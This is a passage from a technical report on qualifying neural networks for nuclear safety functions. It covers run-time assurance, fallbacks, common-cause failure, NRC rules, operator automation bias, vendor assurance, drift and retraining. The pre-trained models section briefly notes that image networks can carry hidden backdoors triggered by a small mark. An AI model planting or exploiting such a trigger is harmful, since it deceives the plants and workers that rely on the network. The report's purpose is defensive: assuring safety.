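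Take a network that controls the water level in a steam generator, where the reactor's heat turns water into steam. The level must stay above 2 metres. Suppose that it can fall by at most 5 centimetres a second even with the feedwater valve in the worst position, and that the simple controller needs four seconds to stop a fall. The decision module checks the level once a second, and the sensor may read 5 centimetres too high. The module must therefore switch at or above this level:

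2.00 + 0.05 × (4 + 1) + 0.05 = 2.30 metres

If these figures hold, the level stays above 2 metres whatever the network outputs. Run-time assurance replaces assumptions about the network with assumptions about the plant, which engineers usually understand better. But an accident can make those assumptions false. For example, a pipe leak could make the level fall faster than 5 centimetres a second, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

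The pattern has worked well in at least one demanding use. Many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that predicts the aircraft's path and takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent. It rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot, and it has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. Here the pilot is the complex controller. The pattern suits this use because the system can measure its distance from danger and because one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response.

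The margin estimator lacks the first of these advantages. The decision module in the steam generator can read the water level directly, but in the shutdown system it would have to rely on indirect signs such as the heat balance, because no instrument measures the true margin.

Shorthill and colleagues built a switch that indirectly checks the predictions of their model of fuel temperature in EBR-II. It scores each prediction by how close the input and the prediction are to training cases. Predictions that score high enough go through, but when a score is too low, the control system can turn to functions that do not depend on learned data.

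They measure the share of accepted predictions that are wrong and the share of correct predictions that the switch rejects. Suppose a model makes 900 correct and 100 wrong predictions. A strict switch might accept 600 of the correct predictions and 6 of the wrong ones. About 1% of the predictions it accepts are then wrong, but it rejects a third of the correct ones. A looser switch might accept 850 correct predictions and 60 wrong ones. It rejects only about 6% of the correct predictions, but about 7% of the predictions it accepts are wrong.

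Shorthill and colleagues suggest prioritizing the first measure over the second where safety matters most. They also advise developers to make the switch slightly stricter than the setting that looks best on their data, to leave a margin for error. This advice is sound if the fallback is harmless, but if every rejection shuts down a reactor, rejecting good predictions is also a safety problem.

### Problems with the fallback

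A shutdown is usually the safest response for the reactor, but the cooling system has to keep working because the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat just after the control rods go in. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which tells the agency's staff how to review digital control systems, notes that some components have more than one safe state. A valve that feeds water to a steam generator should normally stay open after a shutdown, but operators may need it closed if a break in that steam generator caused the accident. A fallback for such a valve has to identify the accident first, and the designers may have given that task to the network.

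Switching to a fallback also takes time. In the pump accident, the logic switched after seven seconds, and the pump rule acted at once because it had been running in the background. If the rule had started only at the switch and needed five seconds of readings, the shutdown demand would have come after 12 seconds, three seconds too late. Fallback functions should therefore run continuously, even though the system doesn't use their outputs most of the time.

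Needless shutdowns have their own risk, because each one makes the plant depend on equipment that must start and work. Suppose that one shutdown in a million leads to fuel damage, and that an oversensitive monitor causes ten needless shutdowns a year. Those shutdowns add a yearly risk of fuel damage of 10 in a million. Suppose also that the network faces one real demand a year and fails on 1 in 1,000, and that the plant's other defences then fail 1 time in 1,000. The network's errors add a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which is a tenth of the risk added by the monitor meant to guard against them.

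The NRC warns its reviewers that some faults can be worse than a failure to act. If a fault starts only part of the emergency cooling but the displays show that all of it has started, operators may take longer to correct the situation than if nothing had started.

A designer can avoid some needless shutdowns by using more than one fallback. Adelard distinguishes the region where the system is effective from the region where it is safe. A dead sensor during steady operation takes the network out of its effective region, but the plant is still safe. The system could return to its conventional rules and keep the plant running, perhaps at lower power, until technicians replace the sensor. It would shut the plant down immediately only if a conventional measurement also showed that the plant was close to a limit.

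### Returning the network to service

If the network resumed control as soon as the monitor accepted an input again, the system might switch back and forth every few seconds during an accident. The threshold for returning control to the network should therefore be stricter than the threshold for removing it. The decision logic might require ten minutes of accepted inputs during steady operation, followed by a person's authorisation.

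That person needs to know why the system rejected the inputs. Adelard distinguishes controlling an error, which stops it from causing more harm, from correcting it so that it does not happen again. In the pump accident, the fallback controlled the error in seconds, but the sensor was still frozen. The plant should save the inputs, the estimates and the time of each switch, because the sensor may be working again when a technician arrives an hour later.

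The three regulators ask designers to decide when and how control can return to the AI after a person has taken over. Adelard also wants users to be able to go back to a trusted earlier state. For a network with fixed weights, going back is simple if a sensor was at fault. If the network was wrong, the earlier state has the same flaw, so the fallback has to stay in use until the licensee has dealt with it.

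### Three channels with the same flaw

Protection systems usually have several redundant channels, each with its own sensors and computer. With two-out-of-three voting, the reactor shuts down if at least two channels demand it, so the system fails if at least two channels fail. If each fails independently on a fraction p of demands, the probability is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million. The voting also prevents one faulty channel from shutting down the reactor by itself.

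A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant channels from one shared cause. If all three channels run the same network and it fails on 1 in 1,000 demands because of an unfamiliar input that reaches all of them, all three fail together. The probability is then 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times higher, and the extra channels have achieved nothing. Even a small share of common failures does most of the damage:

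| Share of each channel's failures that all three have in common | System failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 102 |
| All | 1,000 |

Voting among three channels that run identical networks gives some protection against small, isolated defects, because the channels' sensors never agree exactly. For example, the channels might read pressures of 13.15, 13.25 and 13.35 megapascals. If the network has a defect only between 13.2 and 13.3, the middle channel is wrong and the other two outvote it. Voting gives no protection when the network's output levels off for inputs below its training range, because all three channels are then in the same wide region of error.

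Training a different network for each channel helps less than it seems to if all three learn from the same simulator. Using different measurements and a different principle, such as a rule based on pump speed, provides more useful diversity. The regulators also point out that the same AI system may run at several reactors, so one flaw could affect them all.

The designers must decide how a channel votes when its monitor rejects the input. If a rejection counts as a vote for shutdown, an unfamiliar input that two monitors reject will shut down the reactor, which is the safe result in most accidents. If the system ignores rejected channels, it may have no votes left when all three monitors reject their inputs at once, and only the fallback can act.

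### The NRC's policy on common-cause failure

The NRC has had a policy on common-cause failure in digital systems since 1993 and expanded it in May 2023. It now makes four main demands:

- The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough layers of defence and enough diversity, in proportion to the digital system's importance to risk.
- The applicant must analyse each possible common-cause failure, with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both.
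- The assessment must show that each failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant for risk. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse means of doing the job.
- The main control room must have independent, diverse displays and controls with which operators can start the most important safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose another approach if the plant is as safe.

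The main change in 2023 was to accept risk-informed arguments. An applicant can now avoid adding a diverse automatic system by showing that the failure has little effect on the plant's overall risk.

The branch technical position applies this policy to software, firmware and similar logic, which is broad enough to cover a trained network. It lists identical copies of software as one source of common-cause failure. If the margin estimator could shut down the reactor, it would belong to the most safety-significant category, for which reviewers expect a detailed assessment.

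An applicant may rule out a common-cause failure by testing only if the design is simple enough to be tested with every possible combination and sequence of inputs. The seven sensors' readings can combine in 2 × 10²⁵ ways. At a million tests a second, testing the combinations alone would take more than 600 billion years, so testing cannot rule out a common-cause failure even for this small network.

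The applicant could propose and justify another technique, build enough diversity into the digital system, or rely on a separate backup. Many plants already have a second way to shut down the reactor if the main protection system fails. The backup need not be safety-related, but the applicant must show that it is reliable enough, responds to the same accidents and is unlikely to fail from the same cause. In the example, the pump rule might qualify if it ran on separate equipment, but it would have to be active all the time because a rule triggered by the network's monitor depends on that monitor.

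Finally, the applicant can accept the failure if its consequences are small enough. For a disturbance expected during the plant's lifetime, the calculated radiation release must not exceed 10% of the applicable dose guideline, and the coolant boundary must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline value, but the containment must stay intact as well.

These criteria seem well suited to machine learning because the applicant must assess what happens to the plant if all copies fail together, but need not estimate how often they will. That is an advantage even for conventional digital systems, for which *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) names common-cause failure and reliability estimates as particular challenges. The risk-informed route is less suitable because it needs a probability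 of failure. For unfamiliar inputs, that probability would be little more than a guess unless the applicant assumed that the network always fails.

The policy could still change in practice. The NRC treats common-cause failures in digital systems as "beyond design-basis events", so applicants may analyse them with realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. The licensing overhaul it proposed in July would define that term in the regulations, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The overhaul would also let applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria, the NRC's basic design rules, without a separate exemption. One of those criteria requires designers of protection systems to use diversity "to the extent practical".

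The NRC also released a two-volume draft in March, *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). Its *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)* page describes plans to revise a separate 2021 review guide, for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, in line with the 2023 policy.

### The operator as fallback

Adelard thinks that an AI system will often have to hand over to a person, because a conventional system is unlikely to be able to do the same sophisticated task. It considers the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants to be a "human in the loop", who approves all decisions or the most important ones.

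Whether an operator can serve as the fallback depends first on time. In the pump accident, the rods had to start moving within nine seconds. An operator who needed 30 seconds to notice the alarm, check other instruments and press the button would be too late. In a slow accident, where the margin falls by 0.05 points a second, the same drop from 40% to 10% takes ten minutes, and the operator could be an effective fallback.

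The NRC accepts operator action as a backup only if an evaluation shows that it is feasible and reliable in the time available. The displays and controls the operator uses must also be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the automatic system. Manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, so that a manual shutdown signal does not pass through the faulty computer.

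Even with enough time, people may rely on an automated system instead of looking for other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Operators may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice even when other instruments contradict it. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, uses experimental evidence from several fields to argue that reviewers of nuclear safety documents face the same problem.

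In one large randomised study of clinicians diagnosing written cases, help from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and help from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations helped little, since accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level when the biased model explained its answers. In another experiment, doctors in training read heart traces with a system that researchers had manipulated to give wrong answers, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

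According to the first study's figures, an AI adviser would do more good than harm on average unless it was biased in more than about 20% to 28% of cases. That is reassuring for a clinic but not for a reactor's protection system, because the adviser's few errors may occur during accidents.

Aviation provides evidence from a setting closer to a control room. Pilots in a realistic simulator shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not shut one down because of such an alert. Stein also reports an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed. A second operator may therefore add less protection than a licensee expects.

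All these figures come from other professions. Nuclear operators train in simulators more often than most doctors do, and they learn to distrust single instruments. The three regulators say that reactor operators can usually tell when something is wrong with conventional circuits, because they can memorise the circuits' logic and compare one channel with another. A network has no such logic for them to memorise. In the pump accident, an estimate of 36% is wrong but entirely plausible.

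Operators can also trust the system too little. Adelard warns that people may start to ignore an AI system that raises many false alarms, or one that made an obvious mistake on an easy task soon after it was introduced. Making the monitor more sensitive can therefore make the operator a less reliable fallback, because it can cause more false alarms.

Operators can also lose practice over time. Adelard says that they need to be able, in a sense, to do the AI's task themselves, with conventional tools if necessary. An operator who has relied on the margin estimate for ten years may be out of practice at judging the state of the core from pressure, flow and temperature. That operator would have to take over without warning, probably during an accident and with at least one false reading on the panel.

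Stein finds that training pilots with deliberate failures of the automation helps more than warning them that it might fail, though it does not eliminate the bias. At the plant, instructors could freeze a simulated flow sensor, let the estimate drift and time how long the crew takes to notice. The licensee could also use the results to decide how much time to allow for operator action in the safety case. The NRC has sponsored related research by O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, to develop review guidance on how faulty digital systems affect operators.

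### Can the architecture make up for the component?

The three regulators see system architecture as a possible way to deal with the uncertainty about AI. They wrote that if other components limit the possible outputs, designers may be able to eliminate the consequences of an unexpected failure. On this view, nobody has to understand why a network produces a given output, as long as a well-understood component limits that output before it reaches the reactor. Engineers similarly design plants to stay safe when pumps and valves fail.

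The main difficulty, according to Adelard, is that if a conventional system could work out the right output for every input, the plant would use that system instead of AI. Strict limits also remove much of the benefit of using AI. If the plant is safe whatever the component does within its limits, it would also be safe with a random number generator in the component's place, so the licensee still has to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

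However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A network that proposes fuel arrangements for the next operating cycle could be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful, because engineers can test each proposal with conventional physics software before anyone loads the fuel. Checking is also easier for the steam generator, where the network may control the level more smoothly than the simple controller does, and the decision module only has to monitor the level. In both cases the conventional part provides the safety and the network improves performance.

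The margin estimator's answer is almost as hard to check as to find, so a lot depends on how the owner connects the estimator. Suppose the conventional pump rule fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, the network fails on 1 in 1,000 familiar demands and half of the unfamiliar ones, and the rule and the network fail independently.

| Connection | Failure probability, familiar accident | Failure probability, unfamiliar accident |
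|---|---|---|
| The pump rule works alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either one can shut down the reactor | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both must agree before a shutdown | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 2 |

If either the network or the pump rule can shut down the reactor on its own, even a poor network does not make a missed shutdown more likely. The licensee does not have to claim any benefit from the network, and only has to show that its needless shutdowns are tolerable. If both must agree, the network can block a shutdown that the pump rule would have triggered, which makes the plant less safe in every kind of accident. Even a monitor that caught 90% of the network's failures on unfamiliar inputs would leave a failure probability of about 1 in 20.

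But the owner wanted the network in order to prevent needless shutdowns, and it can't do that unless it can block the pump rule. A compromise would be to let it do so only under fixed conditions, for example when power is below 90% and evenly spread through the core. The engineers would have to show that the reactor can always lose one pump safely under those conditions, but then they could write the exception into the pump rule and do without the network. If the network can block the rule under conditions where they can't show this, the limiter does not protect against a wrong estimate, and the safety case depends on the network.

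Architecture can therefore make a poorly understood component acceptable when the conventional part can keep the plant safe by itself and the component adds a benefit such as efficiency or an extra chance of detecting an accident. The benefit need not be commercial. In the regulators' example, a robot handles hazardous material in a sealed glove box, and the reduction in workers' radiation dose may far outweigh the small risk that the robot damages the box. This reasoning does not apply to a network that can hold off a shutdown, because no limiter simpler than the network can detect when the network is wrong.

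## Vendor quality assurance, retraining and their limits

If a neural network can delay or prevent a shutdown, the licensee has to show that the network itself is good enough. Many licensees will buy such a network from a vendor and receive little more than the weights and a manual, and the vendor may send new weights a year later. Nuclear regulators already have rules for buying equipment and changing a plant, but those rules were written for pumps, relays and conventional software.

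### What a quality programme covers

Appendix B to Part 50 sets 18 criteria for quality assurance in safety-related work. A vendor can run its own Appendix B programme, which the licensee then audits. Five of the criteria matter most for a vendor that develops the margin estimator:

| Criterion | What the vendor could show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| III. Design control | A second engineer checked the choice of inputs and training cases | Whether both engineers overlooked the slipped control rod |
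| IV. Procurement documents | The purchase order states the input domain and the permitted error | How large the error is outside the domain |
| XI. Test control | Staff followed a written procedure and recorded the results | How the network behaves on inputs that nobody tried |
| XVI. Corrective action | The vendor found the cause of each bad estimate and corrected it | Whether the correction caused errors elsewhere |
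| XVII. Records | Each version has a record of its data, settings and results | Whether the data were right |

A vendor's quality assurance programme is good at preventing mix-ups. If the vendor trains 20 versions, tests version 17 and ships version 14 by mistake, comparing the files' hashes would reveal the error. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes it. But if version 17 shows a steady 28% while pressure falls far below the training range, every copy with the right hash will do the same.

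According to CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, the appendix's quality criteria now also cover applicants under Part 53, the newer US rules for reactors of any technology. A draft of Part 53 had its own quality requirements. In *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, NRC commissioner Caputo argued that these were nearly identical to Appendix B and that a new set would harm suppliers with existing programmes.

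The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July would let applicants who meet certain conditions choose a new Appendix T instead of Appendix B. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes criteria that vary with an item's contribution to safety and risk, use terms from other industries and remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". This could make it easier for an ordinary software company to sell to nuclear plants. But if the NRC no longer oversaw the company, the licensee would depend more on its own contract and tests.

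Appendix T is still a proposal. The comment period ended on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The final rule is expected in December, according to Marlin's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), a forum summary of a news report. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's estimate is two months later.

In October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major reactor rule the NRC finalised under the same executive order lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. In principle, those data could include tests of a network, but the applicant would still have to show that they apply to a different reactor.

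### Commercial-grade dedication

Most AI vendors have no Appendix B programme and may not want to build one for a few nuclear orders. US licensees can still buy from them through commercial-grade dedication, the process for accepting an item for safety-related use when it was not made under a nuclear quality programme. The licensee or a specialist company lists the item's critical characteristics, the properties it needs to perform its safety function, and verifies each one. EPRI described four acceptance methods in 1988, and US plants still use them, alone or in combination.

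| Acceptance method | What the buyer does | What it could show about a network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Special tests and inspections | Tests the product after delivery | How accurate the network is on the test inputs |
| 2. Commercial-grade survey | Visits the vendor and checks its controls | That the vendor has procedures for data, training and versions, and follows them |
| 3. Source verification | Watches important steps at the vendor's site | That a particular training run or test happened as the vendor describes |
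| 4. Performance record | Reviews how the product has worked elsewhere | How the network behaved in the conditions other users met |

The first method is in one respect more useful for a network than for a relay, because testing one copy of a network on a given computer tests every copy. Relays vary, so the buyer tests a sample and infers the quality of the rest. Because copies of a network are identical, they also share any flaw.

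The fourth method, which relies on a performance record, is the weakest for functions needed in an accident. A network that has run at 20 plants for five years has 100 plant-years of experience, nearly all of it in ordinary operation. Since 1989 the NRC has advised against relying on a performance record alone, unless the record applies directly to the intended use and the buyer has checked how the manufacturer controls changes. A record of steady full-power operation does not apply directly to a function needed in an accident.

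For digital equipment, the critical characteristics include dependability, which covers qualities such as reliability that a buyer cannot establish by inspecting the product. The buyer instead examines how the developers designed, reviewed and tested it. This works reasonably well when careful design and review make serious errors unlikely. But developers of a neural network can follow every step carefully and still leave an important type of accident out of the training data.

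The simulator that produced the training data needs checking too, because its results serve as much of the network's specification. A separate NRC guide, Regulatory Guide 1.231, covers accepting commercial programs for safety-related design and analysis. A licensee could apply that guide's process to the simulator, even if only the vendor runs it.

### Certificates from third parties

Buyers do not always have to survey the vendor themselves. In Regulatory Guide 1.250 (2022), the NRC endorsed industry guidance on using certificates under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 to support the dedication of digital equipment. An accredited body examines how the manufacturer developed the product and certifies the product for a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Buyers can use the certificate as evidence of dependability, but must still check that the product performs the function the plant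 needs.

The NRC's 2023 draft guide *Quality Assurance Program Criteria (Design and Construction)* similarly proposed endorsing a method that lets licensees and suppliers rely on a laboratory's accreditation instead of surveying its calibration and test services themselves.

A certificate for an industrial controller would support the claim that it multiplies correctly, finishes on time and detects memory faults. The certificate would be equally valid whether the controller ran the margin estimator with good weights or with 145 random numbers. Certifying the trained network would require a standard for judging the training data and the network's behaviour between tests. IEC 61508 does not cover this. Its 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against that use at levels 2 to 4. Adelard's list of recent documents includes ISO/IEC 5469, on functional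 safety and AI, but that is a technical report with no requirements to certify against.

### When the code is correct and the output is wrong

Part 21 of the NRC's regulations requires licensees and suppliers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. This reporting matters more for a neural network than for a pump because one vendor may have sold the same weights to many plants.

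Under Part 21, a deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in a procurement document, and it becomes a defect if it could create a substantial safety hazard. Whether a bad output counts as a deviation therefore depends largely on the purchase order. The network with the narrow spike at 13.25 MPa is an example.

| Requirement in the purchase order | Bad output | Deviation? |
|---|---|---|
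| Every estimate inside the domain is within 3 points | 8 points too high at 13.25 MPa | Yes |
| The average error on the vendor's test set is below 1 point | 8 points too high at 13.25 MPa | No, if the average is still below 1 |
| The vendor trains the network by an approved procedure | 8 points too high at 13.25 MPa | No, if the vendor followed the procedure |
| Every estimate inside the domain is within 3 points | Steady 28% as pressure falls to 11 MPa | No, because the input is outside the domain |

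In the last case the fault may lie with the input monitor, the fallback or the domain document, and the licensee should investigate it under its own corrective action programme. In the second and third cases the licensee has bought a network that can miss an accident, but may have no deviation to report against the vendor. A purchase order should therefore limit the error in each output as well as the average error.

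A vendor may not know enough about the plant to judge whether a bad output is dangerous. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation must tell its purchasers or the affected licensees within five working days of determining that it cannot, and they then evaluate it. If a company other than the developer dedicates a commercial product, that company takes on the duty to evaluate deviations and report defects. The developer of a free image model on the internet does not have this duty and probably has no list of the plants that use the model.

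According to the eCFR, Part 53 has similar duties for dedicated items, and some permit and licence holders must also report breakdowns in a quality assurance programme. The duty to report breakdowns could matter if a vendor discovered that its staff had skipped the checks on 2,000 training cases, because those cases could have affected the weights even if nobody had yet seen a wrong output.

These rules may change. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the aims of a second NRC proposal, from September, include clearer and updated defect reporting. The NRC's May proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), also lists Part 21 among the regulations it affects. A revision would be a good opportunity to explain when a wrong output from a correctly built network counts as a deviation.

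### The two UK legs

UK practice calls for both production excellence and independent confidence-building, and a strong case for one does not remove the need for the other. For a bought network, production excellence would cover the vendor's development standards, quality management and test programme. If the licensee finds a weakness, it should apply a compensating measure that addresses it directly. For example, if the vendor has lost the record of which simulator version produced 5,000 of the training cases, extra tests of the control room display would not fill that gap, but the licensee could ask the vendor to run those cases again with a known version and compare the answers.

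For the second leg, a team independent of the vendor would examine the final network. The team could simulate accidents it chose, preferably with a different simulator, and run the statistical tests. It could also attempt formal proofs if the network is as small as the margin estimator. The team needs the exact weights that the plant will use, because evidence about an earlier version proves little.

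UK licensees already assess smart instruments, which are sensors and other devices with built-in software. Manufacturers usually sell these devices to many industries and do not design them for nuclear use. Licensees assess production excellence with a shared questionnaire called EMPHASIS and then carry out independent checks, often under confidentiality agreements. A licensee could add questions about data to the questionnaire, but a vendor's answers would not replace the independent checks.

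The US process can produce much the same evidence, since a buyer may combine tests with a survey. But a buyer who relies mainly on a survey and a certificate would examine how the vendor works and barely examine what the network does.

### A worked case from Idaho

In 2021, Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory and the company Technology Resources worked through this problem on paper for computer vision. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* examines two tasks that take up many staff hours each day. In the first, a camera and a network read analogue gauges, even from an oblique angle. A plant has several thousand analogue instruments, and staff still read many of them by eye. In the second, a network monitors a video feed for fire, a job now done by people on fire watch.

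The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the network replaces a safety-related or risk-significant system. They compared this case with the US requirements for digital control equipment, including design control, design verification, software quality and commercial-grade dedication. They wrote the analysis as a research study for the US Department of Energy and state that it should not be used as a guideline.

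One of the main concerns is that vendors often train image networks on public datasets, and it is not always possible to tell how much these datasets overlap. Overlap between training and test data can make a network look more accurate than it is. Suppose a network that reads gauges misreads 0.1% of the photographs it trained on and 5% of new ones. If 800 of the 1,000 test photographs were also in its training data, it will misread about 11 of the 1,000. The vendor will report an error rate of 1.1%, but the rate in the plant, where every photograph is new, will be 5%.

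Overlap in training data also weakens diversity. Suppose a licensee buys gauge readers from two vendors, each of which misreads 1% of photographs, and raises an alarm when the two readings disagree. If their errors are independent, both misread the same photograph about once in 10,000. If half of each reader's errors come from flaws in the same public dataset, both misread about 1 in 200, and they may well agree on the wrong answer. Al Rashdan and colleagues conclude that the independence of such models is questionable and that they may be vulnerable to common-cause failure.

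An Appendix B programme could require each vendor to list its datasets, but this would help only partly, because both vendors may be unaware that two public collections contain the same photographs. A better check is to test the gauge reader on new photographs taken in the plant after the vendor has fixed the weights, since these cannot have been in the training data. The photographs should include dirty glass, glare and steep angles, and a person should read each gauge carefully to provide the correct answer.

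The same check is much harder for fire detection. Staff can photograph a thousand gauges in a few days, but they cannot set fires in a cable room. They would have to rely on fires staged elsewhere, and a network that recognises those may miss a smouldering cable behind a duct. The evidence for the fire detector would therefore be much weaker than for the gauge reader, even if the paperwork for both were equally good.

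### Pre-trained models and undisclosed data

Vendors rarely train a large image network from scratch. They usually start with a pre-trained model, which another developer has trained on a large general dataset, and adjust it with a smaller dataset of their own. A weld inspection network might begin with a model trained on millions of everyday photographs and then learn from 4,000 X-ray images. The vendor can fully document the X-ray images but may know almost nothing about the photographs used in the original training.

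The developer of the original model may keep its training data secret for commercial or legal reasons. The licensee then cannot check whether that data overlaps with its own test data or contained mistakes that still affect the network. Someone could also have tampered with the original model. Security researchers have built image networks that work normally until a particular small mark appears in the picture, and such a flaw can survive later training. Test images without the mark would not reveal it.

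Vendors may also share suppliers, so weld inspection networks sold by three vendors under different names could all have started from the same model. A licensee that bought two of them for diversity would get less diversity than it expected. The licensee can easily ask each vendor which model it started from, since the vendor could answer without revealing much about its own methods.

A small network avoids most of these problems. The margin estimator has 145 weights and needs no pre-trained model. A vendor could train it from random starting values on documented simulations, and a second team could repeat the training and compare the results. This is another reason to follow the three regulators' advice to use the simplest technology that meets the need.

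### What a licensee could demand

A licensee has the most influence before it signs the contract. It could ask for these items:

| Demand | What the licensee would do with it |
|---|---|
| **Data ranges**, including combinations and rates of change | Compare them with the accident analysis and find the gaps |
| **Known failures**, including those of rejected versions | Check whether the plant could meet similar conditions |
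| **Raw test results**, with the input, output and correct answer for each test | Look for clusters of errors that an average would hide |
| **The right to test independently**, with no limit on the number of tests | Try accidents that the vendor did not choose |
| **Notice of changes** to the weights, data, simulator or supporting software | Decide which tests to repeat before installing the new version |

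Raw results can change a licensee's decision. Suppose a vendor reports that 99.9% of 15,000 estimates were within 3 points of the right answer. The network may be acceptable if the 15 failures are scattered and small, but the licensee should reject it if all 15 are pipe breaks in which it overstated the margin by 10 points or more.

The contract should also prevent the vendor from changing the network remotely. Some companies run their models on their own servers and update them without a new version number. For a safety-related function, the plant needs a fixed copy of the network on its own equipment. The plant also needs the supporting software, because converting the weights to a less precise number format to suit a cheaper chip can change the outputs. Reactors can run for 60 years or more, so the licensee should arrange for an independent party to keep the training data and code in case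 the vendor closes.

### Drift after approval

A network with fixed weights can become less accurate because the plant around it changes. In data drift, the inputs change. If a coolant flow reading creeps up by 0.2 percentage points a month, it will be 3.6 points too high after 18 months. It will still be inside the training range, and the heat balance will be off by far less than the permitted 30 points, so the monitor will not reject it. Because the reading overstates the coolant flow, the network may overstate the margin.

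In concept drift, the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same. As fuel burns, or after a new fuel design goes in, the same seven readings may correspond to a smaller margin, which no check on the readings alone can detect.

A network that keeps learning in service could adapt to slow changes by itself, but Adelard considers proving such a system safe to be infeasible in most cases. Licensees will therefore probably keep the weights fixed and check for drift separately.

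Monthly averages of the heat-balance mismatch would reveal the flow sensor's gradual drift. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the engineers could investigate whenever the average moved by more than 1 point, which the drift would cause in about five months. To check for concept drift, they could run 200 recorded inputs through the physics simulation each month, using the current state of the fuel, and compare the results with the network's estimates. This would test the network only against the simulation, which may not match the plant.

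The plant should log every rejected input with the time, the plant state, the reason for the rejection and the readings before and after it. If there are usually 20 separate rejections a month and they occur independently, chance alone would produce 35 or more in fewer than 1 month in 600. The engineers should count a burst of rejections from one disturbance as a single event, or an ordinary pump failure could look like drift.

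Engineers can also use the log to find new training data. Real disturbances that the monitor rejected are valuable because they come from conditions the training data lacked. But the log will also contain readings from frozen sensors and swapped signals, which an engineer has to separate out first. If the network trained on these as true readings, it could learn to accept the faults that the monitor is meant to catch.

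A low number of rejections is weaker evidence because it may mean either that the plant is staying inside the domain or that the monitor's threshold is too loose. The log does not show unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepted.

### Retraining and the tests it calls for

When engineers correct a line of conventional code, they can often trace which functions use it and concentrate their tests there. They can't do this after retraining a neural network, because any of its outputs may have changed.

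Suppose the old version of the margin estimator was wrong by more than 3 points in 12 of 15,000 test cases, and the new version is wrong by that much in 9. A case-by-case comparison shows that the new version corrected 9 of the old errors, kept 3 and introduced 6. If all six new errors occur in cases involving large pipe breaks, the new version may be more dangerous than the old one despite making fewer errors. A licensee should therefore ask for the list of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

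Some of the earlier evidence survives retraining:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of conventional range and rate checks | Still valid if the code and limits are unchanged |
| Boundary and coverage tests of the network | Repeat them all |
| Formal proofs about the network | Calculate them again with the new weights |
| Statistical tests | Start again from zero, with newly drawn demands |
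| Error allowance and shutdown threshold | Recalculate them |
| Monitor scores that depend on the training data | Recalculate the scores and repeat the detection and false alarm tests |
| Tests of the fallback and voting | Still valid if the connections and timing are unchanged |
| Operator training | Repeat it if the estimate now behaves differently in an accident |

For a network as small as the margin estimator, computers could repeat the formal proof in minutes and the statistical tests in about two weeks. The human work would take longer, because people have to review the new data, examine each failure and decide whether the demand profile is still right.

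Before switching to the new version, the plant could run it in the background alongside the old one and record where their outputs differ. This takes little effort and can find problems in ordinary operation. A few months without an accident would not show how the versions differ in one, so the trial cannot replace the simulated tests.

### When a US plant may change software without approval

Under § 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, a licensee may change its plant without prior approval if the change does not affect the technical specifications, which are the binding operating limits in its licence, and does not meet any of eight criteria. Three of the criteria are particularly relevant to a network. The licensee needs approval if the change would:

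- make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety analysis
- depart from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis uses

Replacing the conventional pump rule with the margin estimator would probably need approval. A licensee would have to consider whether all channels could be wrong in the same way, with a result that the safety analysis does not cover. The shutdown threshold is also likely to be in the technical specifications. Even a later retraining could then need approval if it changed the network's error so that engineers had to move the threshold from 17% to 18%.

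The likelihood criterion is easy to misapply if failure rates are compared only on familiar demands. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses treats a doubling of the chance of malfunction as more than a minimal increase. Suppose the pump rule fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and tests support the same figure for the network on familiar demands. The allowance for unfamiliar demands could raise the network's failure probability to 11 in 10,000, which is far more than double the pump rule's.

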